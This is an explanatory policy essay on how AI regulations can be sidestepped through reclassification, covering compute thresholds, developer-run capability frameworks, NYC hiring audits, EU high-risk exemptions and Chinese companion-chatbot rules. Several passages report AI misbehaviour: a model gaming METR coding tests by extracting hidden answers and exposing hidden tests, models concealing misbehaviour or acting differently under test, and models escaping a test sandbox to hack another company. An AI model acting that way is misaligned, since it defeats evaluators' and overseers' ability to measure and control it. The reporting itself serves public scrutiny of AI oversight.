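No training-compute threshold counts the computation used when a model runs. An operator can get better results from a finished model, without training it further, by giving it more time to think, a web browser or a tool for running code. OpenAI's o3 scored much higher with tools than without them. The analysis's main commercial example is Claude Code, which gives Anthropic's Claude models programming tools. A training-compute threshold cannot distinguish a model with these tools from the same model working alone, because the training was identical.

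### Whether dodging defeats itself

Heim and Koessler argue that reclassification is less of a problem for compute thresholds because a developer that cuts training compute to stay under a threshold will usually end up with a less capable model, which is generally less dangerous. To bring Llama 3.1 405B under 10^25, Meta would have had to train it on about 4.1 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion, or shrink it to about 107 billion parameters. Subaru gave up very little when it raised the Outback by an inch or so, whereas Meta would have lost much of what made the model worth building.

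They also list practical advantages. A developer can easily calculate training compute in advance, and a company that rents out chips can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Larger training runs cost more, so a compute threshold mostly exempts small companies. Measures of what a model can do are better proxies for risk, but nobody can apply them before the model exists.

Heim and Koessler's argument about dodging thresholds holds for a given model design and training method. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist whose 2024 critique they answer, doubts that compute tracks risk well and expects thresholds to become obsolete quickly. Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms gradually let developers reach the same capability with less compute, but they describe this as slow technical progress, not active circumvention. They also want the threshold to serve only as a first filter.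 Crossing it would trigger reporting and testing, and the test results would determine which safeguards a developer needs.

The first part of that reply works for improvements that everyone eventually adopts, but much less well for distillation. In the worked example, the developer does more total computation than if it had trained the student alone, and gets a better student, but the part that counts toward the threshold is small. Nvidia did something similar with the A800 and H20 chips, which were weaker on what the export rules measured but kept much of their value in other respects. Whether avoiding the threshold is self-defeating therefore depends on how easily a developer can move useful computation from counted stages to uncounted ones, and in 2026 the state laws leave quite a lot of room for that.

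The filter argument has a similar limit, because a first filter does more harm by missing a dangerous model than by catching a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold can test it and show that it is harmless, but a dangerous model below the threshold may not get that examination. Distillation and reasoning training both produce such misses. Regulators can reduce the damage with powers to designate individual models (see "Rule designs that resist reclassification, and what each costs").

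Heim and Koessler also recommend counting less compute than the laws do. They would measure only pre-training, because the research linking compute to performance concerned pre-training, later stages used little compute (usually about 1% of the pre-training amount, and at most about 14% for the language models they knew of), and companies fine-tune models too often to measure it every time.

The second reason soon weakened. According to the Epoch analysis, compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At the slower end of that range, reasoning training that began at 1% of pre-training compute would overtake it in about fourteen months. Developers would soon run out of chips to sustain that growth, but a few more months of it would have made a pre-training count misleading. The legislators who included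 reinforcement learning therefore made the better choice. The third reason still has force, and it may explain why the Commission asks modifiers to compare their compute with a rough fraction of the original model's.

### Drift so far

None of these examples shows a developer choosing a training run to stay under a legal threshold, and they look much more like drift. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, months before the EU's duties applied, and had a limited supply of slower chips to train it on. V3's training compute was a third of the EU threshold, and a developer aiming for the threshold would have had no reason to stop so far below it. Distillation is older than all these laws, and lower running costs are reason enough to use it.

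Companies also have little incentive to dodge the state laws. The duties are mostly writing, publishing and reporting, and California's fines are capped at $1 million per violation. California's legislature noted that the major developers had already begun publishing risk frameworks voluntarily. A company about to spend $140 million on a training run would have little reason to weaken its product to avoid that work. Deliberate avoidance seems more likely in the EU, where the duties are more demanding and the threshold is low enough that many more companies are near it.

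A cluster of models just under the threshold would be difficult to detect, because there are few large models and outsiders often have to estimate their training compute. If those estimates are off by up to a factor of two in either direction, models trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would appear to range from about 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25, on both sides of the threshold. A developer could also stay under it by leaving some compute out of its count, much as some French firms reported only 49 employees to stay under a threshold of 50.

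### How many models the lines will catch

New methods let some capable models stay below the compute thresholds, but growing budgets are pushing others above them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028.

| Line | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
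| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

In the median forecast, the total number of models above the EU threshold grows more than fivefold between April 2025 and the end of 2028, and the total above the American threshold grows about fortyfold. The number of new models above each threshold is also forecast to increase every year.

To get these figures, Kumar and Manning projected that the world's total computing for AI would grow about 4.1 times a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this share among models of different sizes in the proportions they found in data from 2017 to 2023. The growth rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, and they call the weighting subjective. The method also assumes that developers will keep devoting computing to large training runs much as they did before reasoning models.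 If they put more of it into distillation and running models, fewer models will cross the thresholds.

The forecast counts models rather than legal duties. Some of the models will never be on sale in Europe or America, and Kumar and Manning add that the rules themselves could make companies less willing to release models above a threshold. However, their count also leaves out companies that modify someone else's model and become responsible for it, which would add to the number of duties.

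A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time, which is a mixed result for the regulator. California's legislature wanted to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". If the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, they pass from 10^25 to 10^26 in about eighteen months, and a model that was at the frontier becomes ordinary. The revenue test in the American states will spare smaller companies the heavier duties, but the EU's compute threshold has no such test. Yet raising the threshold to keep up would exempt models that are as capable as before, while better methods are making models below the threshold more capable too. Heim and Koessler acknowledge good reasons to move the threshold in either direction.

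Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. In their median forecast, it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This would keep the regulator's workload steady, but a developer starting a training run couldn't be sure whether a competitor's larger run would raise the threshold above its model. The threshold could also exempt a model because someone else had trained a larger one, even though the exempted model was no safer than before.

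SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Raw training compute does well on all three. A count that included teachers, reward models and synthetic data would follow capability more closely, but it would be harder for developers to predict and much harder for outsiders to check. The legislature also conceded in SB 53 that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that it might then need another law.

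## Capability thresholds that developers measure themselves

Training compute is a poor guide to what a distilled or heavily tuned model can do, so an alternative is to test the model itself. The largest AI developers do this under safety frameworks that describe how they will look for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. Each company sets its own threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its model has crossed it.

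### From a test to a safeguard

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each, the company can rate a model High or Critical, the more serious level. Staff test a new model, and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. When OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models in 2025, the group determined that neither reached High in any category.

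Safeguards depend on a model's level. For a model at High in cybersecurity, for example, the framework provides for measures to stop it from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

Assigning a level from test results always requires judgement. A High rating in cybersecurity means roughly that a model could help to cause significant harm through hacking. A company can't test this with real attacks, so it relies on proxies such as coding exercises and simulated networks, and the committee has to decide what a good score on these implies about real-world harm. Two honest committees could disagree about that, as they would not about a measurement such as a car's ground clearance.

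Each level is also a notch, where a small difference in measured capability changes which safeguards are required. A model just short of High can go on sale without the extra safeguards, which may take months to build and can make the product less useful. Unlike a carmaker, a developer may not have to change its product to qualify for the lighter requirements. It could choose an easier test or interpret a borderline result in its own favor.

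### How California made the frameworks binding

These frameworks began as voluntary promises. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers above its compute and revenue thresholds to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets its capability thresholds and tests for them, what precautions it takes when a model reaches them, and how it reviews the test results and precautions before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. It covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident.

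The Act contains no capability level, test or safeguard of its own. It requires each developer to write its own and follow them, whereas NHTSA sets one definition of a light truck for all carmakers. In an analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as taking a "very light-touch approach".

A company may also change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. On the Act's wording, it could raise a threshold on 1 June, release a model on 2 June that would have met the old threshold, and publish its reasons by 1 July. The release report would give the public some warning, because it must cover the steps taken under the framework. The company would also find it awkward to justify raising a threshold the day before a release.

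A company commits a violation if it breaks a promise, but generally not if it makes a weak one, so strict and precise commitments carry more legal risk than vague ones. This gives developers a legal reason to promise less, though concern for their reputation and customers who want evidence of care may push them the other way.

### Three time horizons for one model

Even a developer that wants to classify its model correctly may not get a usable measurement. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

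GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

In a hypothetical example of why the treatment of cheating matters, a model makes ten attempts at tasks of each length. Two attempts at each length fail without cheating, and the model cheats on more of the others as the tasks get longer.

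| Task length | Honest successes | Cheating attempts | Success rate if cheating counts as failure | If cheating is left out | If cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 7 | 1 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 5 | 3 | 50% | 71% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 3 | 5 | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 2 | 6 | 20% | 50% | 80% |

The success rate falls to one half on 4-hour tasks if cheating counts as failure, and on 16-hour tasks if the tester excludes attempts that involved cheating. If cheating counts as success, the rate stays above one half even on the longest task, so the horizon is longer than any task tested. The 16-hour figure is also uncertain, because excluding the cheating leaves only four attempts at that length.

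METR's results followed the same pattern. Its usual method, which treats cheating as failure, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Leaving the cheating out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, the last of which is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success gave over 270 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. A law with a 40-hour threshold would have covered the model under every scoring method except the usual one.

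The best way to score cheating depends on the purpose of the test. A customer who wants working software should treat it as failure. Someone worried about danger has less reason to, since a model that cheats on a task might also be able to do it honestly, and breaking into a hidden test is itself a small act of hacking. But counting every cheat as a success can overstate the model's ability, because copying an answer is often much easier than working it out. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

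METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That is reasonable when a test fails, but it makes the level depend on expert opinion, which is harder for outsiders to check than a number.

### One model, two sets of software

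A score also depends on the harness, the software that presents tasks to a model and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the same model under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next, and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

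| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than any change in reasoning effort. Using the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off, the model beat its best score in the Standard harness by 34 points. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7%.

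ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because the Standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter comes closer to what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. Comparing a score of one kind with a score of the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, TNW included, compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

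No safety rule depends on ARC-AGI-3, but developers who test for dangerous abilities face the same choices of harness and effort. The higher score is usually the better guide in these tests, since a criminal would use the best software available. Better software can also appear after release, so a model correctly measured below a threshold at launch may be above it a year later.

Developers have good reason to look for a better harness on a benchmark they want to win. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores, then found that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history tripled them. A low score on a test of weapons knowledge would make it easier to release a model on schedule, so staff might be less inclined to question it. This difference in effort can arise without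 dishonesty and would be very hard for outsiders to detect.

### Disputes over labels

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the report on safety testing that usually accompanies its models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model "is not a frontier model" (AllSides, 2025). According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), the company's reason was that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks.

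The comparison was accurate, but it makes "frontier" depend on what else the company sells. By that definition, a developer with one excellent model could release any number of slightly weaker ones without a report. A weaker model isn't necessarily safer. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. SB 53 has since closed this loophole in California for models above its compute threshold, because its definition of a frontier model doesn't depend on a developer's other products.

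Google's dispute was about what counts as a release. On 25 March 2025, the company made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use and said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" (Fortune, 2025). It did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, at the time. According to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns against rapid AI development, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company considered this an "experimental" release. Google published a short model card 22 days after making the model available, TIME reported.

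Sixty British lawmakers later signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking commitments made at an international summit in 2024. They asked it to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5. Google could have tested the model thoroughly and still published the results late.

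The word "experimental" could still matter under SB 53. The Act requires a release report when a company deploys a model, but its definition of deployment excludes giving outsiders access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. A company might argue that it released a free preview mainly to collect feedback. That argument looks weak when anyone can use the model for anything, but it might work for a preview limited to a few thousand business customers.

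Google also said it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family", according to Fortune. One governance expert worried that this would leave out versions tuned for work such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial.

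The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first to involve an alleged breach of SB 53. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and alleged that the company had released the model without them. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company answered that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

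OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed, but also that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous.

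OpenAI had openly put the model in the stricter class. The dispute was over a second condition that determined whether the class had any consequences, and OpenAI itself said nobody could measure that condition directly.

Under SB 53, a misleading statement is not a violation if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but the duty to follow the framework has no such exception. If a court accepted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading could excuse what it said about the release, but not the missing safeguards. OpenAI could have avoided the question by rewriting the disputed sentence before the release and publishing its reasons. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law lets a developer choose its own plan and change it as needed.

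The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No finding on the complaint has become public.

### When the threshold changes

A developer that dislikes a threshold can also rewrite it openly. OpenAI used to say it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", but it dropped this commitment in April 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Under the new framework it can sell a model rated High, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex. The old framework rated risk, which safeguards can reduce, and the new one rates ability, so the two are hard to compare. Some safety experts welcomed the update's clearer categories and greater attention to models that might copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others were worried.

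In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A serious argument for the change is that if one company stops while its rivals continue, the most advanced models may soon come from the companies least concerned about safety. The drawback is that companies in a close race seldom have a significant lead, so the promise to pause lapses when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

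Neither change is reclassification in the usual sense, and some revision is unavoidable. Developers writing frameworks in 2023 could not have anticipated agents that work for hours on their own, and a company that kept to an outdated test would learn nothing from it. But unlike a carmaker, which has to persuade NHTSA to loosen the definition of a truck, an AI developer can make the change itself and only has to publish its reasons.

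### Choosing the stricter level

Several of OpenAI's decisions went against its immediate commercial interest. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web, with the safeguards it uses for models with High capability in biology. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level and was acting as a precaution. It took the same precaution for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, the model whose release led to the complaint under SB 53.

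In September 2026 OpenAI went further and announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It restricted the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Its choice of Critical over High suggests that it was not trying to stay below every threshold.

OpenAI's decision to withhold abilities that security firms would presumably have paid for is much harder to explain as advertising than the "Critical" label alone, which might attract customers by implying that the model is extraordinarily powerful. These cases show that developers don't always choose the lighter class. They don't show how often a developer gave itself the benefit of the doubt on a model it placed lower, because outsiders can't distinguish such a decision from a correct one.

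### What outsiders can check

The best outside evidence on those lower placements comes from METR, and so far it mostly supports OpenAI. METR also judged the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on previous models, with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 42 minutes. For the GPT-5.6 Sol review, OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without the usual restrictions, access to its raw reasoning, and information about incidents inside the company. The model had cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI had noticed and reported it, which reassured METR that the company would probably notice something worse. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

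METR discloses that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of its review. It says that this did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on private information, so it asks readers not to treat the review as formal oversight. A US laboratory testing Nvidia's H200 chips before export has a simpler job because it can measure a chip's speed without asking Nvidia what happened inside the company.

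SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer uses outside assessors, and each release report to say how involved they were. Unlike the Illinois law, it doesn't require an audit, but it protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General that it has broken the Act, and a large developer must give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Ford's case was settled by company records, a contract and a production code. These protections could matter more than they seem to, because the evidence that a company had understated a model's abilities would probably be in its internal messages.

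In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The incident led to California's first lawsuit against a developer over such dangers. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices but doesn't mention SB 53. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the alleged practices. Fines under SB 53, by contrast, are capped. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory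 has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports.

The attack happened during testing, and a release report is due only on deployment. Developers must report an incident when someone dies or is injured, when harm reaches the catastrophic scale, or when a model deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that injured nobody doesn't clearly fit any of these. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to cover such cases. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information.

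## AI rules that depend on how a system is said to be used

Compute thresholds and developers' capability levels apply to a model regardless of how people later use it. Other AI rules apply only to certain uses, such as sorting job applicants or acting as a virtual companion. These rules can therefore apply to a program in one office but not in another, and the company that sells or uses the program is usually the first to decide whether they apply.

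### Hiring software in New York

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers "automated employment decision tools". According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an employer may not use one unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received notice.

An independent auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and gender category by dividing the category's selection rate by the rate of the category that the tool selects most often. If a tool recommends 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a published ratio of 0.75 in a case against the employer.

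The law covers a tool only if its score, ranking or recommendation "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, this happens only when the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. The law applies, for example, if an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight, an interview 30% and a work sample 30%. If the employer changes the weights to 35%, 35% and 30%, the score no longer outweighs the interview, and the law stops applying unless the employer uses the score to overrule the other results.

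Few recruiters use written weights, which makes the question harder. A recruiter who receives 1,000 applications and reads only the 50 with the highest scores has let the software reject the other 950 on its own. She might still sincerely say that she makes every hiring decision. Her employer has to decide whether that counts as relying on the output alone, and outsiders can't see how she uses the scores.

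### What 18 audits can show

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers for the audit reports and notices that the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than one employer in twenty had posted an audit.

The 18 audits among the 391 employers don't give a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the employers were using a covered tool. If 20 were, the rate would be 90%, and if 235 were, it would be about 8%. An employer without an audit may use no such software, may use it in a way the law doesn't cover, or may be breaking the law, and its website looks the same in each case. The researchers call this null compliance.

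*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" to decide whether New York City's Local Law 144 covers them. They have that discretion more in practice than in law. An employer that wrongly decides it is exempt is in breach, and according to Bryq's *NYC Local Law 144*, penalties accumulate for each day it keeps using the tool. But an employer that considers itself exempt doesn't have to tell anyone or record its reasons, so the city has nothing to review. An employer could even commission an audit, dislike the result, and then give the tool's score less weight instead of publishing the audit.

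In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The audit's findings included inconsistent handling of complaints and little checking on the city's own initiative, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's consumer and worker protection department, which enforces the law, agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

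The auditors also reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, compared with the one the department had found, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) from the compliance website RiskTemplate. Bryq, which sells hiring software, reports that the department identified no violations. Both accounts could be right, since a possible breach becomes a violation only if the department establishes one. Either way, readers can infer little about how fair the tools are from the shortage of published audits, or about how many employers comply from the shortage of penalties.

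### The EU's high-risk list and its exemption

The EU's AI Act also regulates by purpose. It treats software as high-risk if it is intended for uses listed in Annex III, which covers areas including recruitment, credit, education and migration. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, meet standards for their training data and keep technical documentation, among other duties. The "intended purpose" is the one the provider gives in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents, so the provider's own description helps determine its duties.

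Article 6(3) then lets a provider declare that a system on the list is not high-risk. As Cuatrecasas, a law firm, summarises it, the system must meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in decisions without replacing human assessment.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

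Turning unstructured data into structured data is an example of a narrow procedural task, according to Freshfields.

A system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates them using their personal data, doesn't qualify for the exemption. In its *Employment Spotlight*, McCann FitzGerald expects this to disqualify a substantial proportion of the AI used in human resources. Human involvement matters much less than in New York. A hiring tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a person makes the final choice (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*).

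### One CV screener, two descriptions

Suppose a company sells a program that reads CVs, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 against the job advertisement, and shows recruiters the applications in order of score. The company could describe the program as a tool that ranks applicants, or as one that organises applications for recruiters to assess.

| Question | "Ranks applicants by suitability" | "Organises applications for recruiters" |
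|---|---|---|
| Is the use on the list? | Yes, recruitment | Yes, recruitment |
| Which exemption does the provider claim? | None | Preparatory task |
| Does the program evaluate people from personal data? | Yes | Yes, because it still scores them |
| Correct class | High-risk | High-risk |

The gentler description doesn't change whether the program qualifies, but it may lead the provider to say that it does. To qualify, the company would have to remove the score, which is probably the feature recruiters were paying for, and have the program only copy each applicant's education and past jobs into a standard form.

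The company might instead sell the form-filler and the ranking software as separate products and claim the exemption for the form-filler. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit this option. Freshfields reads them as exempting only components that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. A form-filler that exists to supply data to the ranking software would fail that test.

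Under the draft, a provider also can't avoid the high-risk rules by excluding hiring in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote the program for hiring. This matters most for general-purpose chatbots, since an employer can paste in 200 CVs and ask for the best ten. If the provider presents such a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose.

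A provider that excludes high-risk uses in all its materials can shift legal responsibility for them to its customers. An employer that adapts a chatbot to screen applicants, against the provider's stated purpose, may become the legal provider of a high-risk system. Few employers will realise this has happened. The guidelines will not be binding, even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

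### What the Omnibus changed

A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. New York's law has no comparable requirements. Registration would show who claimed an exemption and for what, but not which providers ignored the Act altogether.

The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act, would have abolished this registration. Parliament and the Council of member states' governments restored it with simpler content, according to the law-firm briefing *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026). The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), states that registration "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

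However, the Omnibus removed the entry's short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt and its list of member states where the system is available. The provider must still describe the purpose and name the condition it relies on. A program that really only fills in forms and the disguised ranking program could therefore have the same entry, "organises job applications, preparatory task". National authorities can request the full assessment, but a journalist or a rejected applicant would no longer see even a summary of the reasons. The change seems to save providers little work, since they have to write the assessment anyway.

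For AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices, the Omnibus relies less on what the provider says. Software counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety or property. It also counts if its failure would endanger health and safety, even when the provider describes it as a convenience. If a fault in a lift's door-closing software could crush someone's hand, the maker couldn't avoid the rules by describing the software as a way to shorten waiting times.

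The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The main reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a note updated that month. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates are fixed and don't depend on the remaining standards.

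The date the high-risk duties start is also a threshold. A high-risk system already on the market before then must meet the duties only if its design later changes significantly, and selling one copy in time exempts every later copy of the same type and model. A company that first sells its CV screener on 1 December 2027 could keep selling it to private employers without meeting the duties, but a rival that starts a day later could not. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they were first sold before the start date.

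This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone. A significant change could bring the screener under the Act even if it made the screener less biased. But hiring software improves quickly, so a vendor that froze its product for long would probably lose customers.

### Companions withdrawn in China

Chinese chatbot makers responded differently to a rule about use, by shutting down humanlike personas. In April 2026 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, issued rules for AI services that imitate human interaction, effective 15 July. The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* explains that providers must warn against excessive use and intervene when they detect addiction. The rules ban content that provokes extreme emotions in minors, content that fosters dependence at the expense of real relationships,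 and training on sensitive conversations.

Ten days before the rules took effect, Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable the customised agents in their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen. Users could create a character with a few lines of text, and popular choices included virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, copies of pop idols and unlicensed therapists. Tencent had already withdrawn the same feature from its chatbot, Yuanbao, in June.

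The withdrawals suggest that the rules partly worked as intended. Their drafters were worried about emotional attachment, and Doubao, which has over 300 million monthly users, stopped offering virtual partners inside an everyday chatbot. But the rules did not ban custom characters, and a character that drilled students in English grammar was withdrawn along with the virtual girlfriends. Some users objected that they were losing long-term companions.

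Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*, so ByteDance moved at least part of the service instead of ending it. Splitting a product usually helps a company avoid a rule, but here it may put the riskiest conversations in an app designed to comply. The move would count in the rule's favour if that app warns users and steps in as required, and against it if users switch to services that do neither.

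ByteDance may have had other reasons. It cited only "product adjustment" in Doubao's notice, and an industry observer quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) named weak commercial prospects alongside compliance. The rules are more likely to be the main cause, given the timing, which three competitors shared.

These companies withdrew a feature while many New York employers published nothing, probably in part because outsiders can see a chatbot's characters but can't watch a recruiter sort applications. Anyone can open a chatbot and see a virtual girlfriend, so ByteDance could hardly decide in private that its characters were not human-like.

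### The case for letting companies decide

The main defence of self-classification is that regulators cannot review every system. Even a small vendor may sell several products and update them every few weeks, and most will be harmless. If officials had to approve each description in advance, software that fills in forms would wait in the same queue as software that rejects applicants. The provider also knows best what its software does. The Commission's draft therefore makes providers responsible for classification, under the supervision of national authorities.

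ByteDance faced a similar problem with its own product, where it could not easily judge which user-created characters might foster dependence. Closing the whole feature meant it did not have to. A regulator that insisted on checking everything first might push other companies to close features too.

The defence is weaker for New York. A shortage of inspectors explains why the city didn't inspect every employer, but not why the department found one possible problem in a group of companies where the state's auditors found 17. The shortage also doesn't require the city to let employers exempt themselves without leaving any record.

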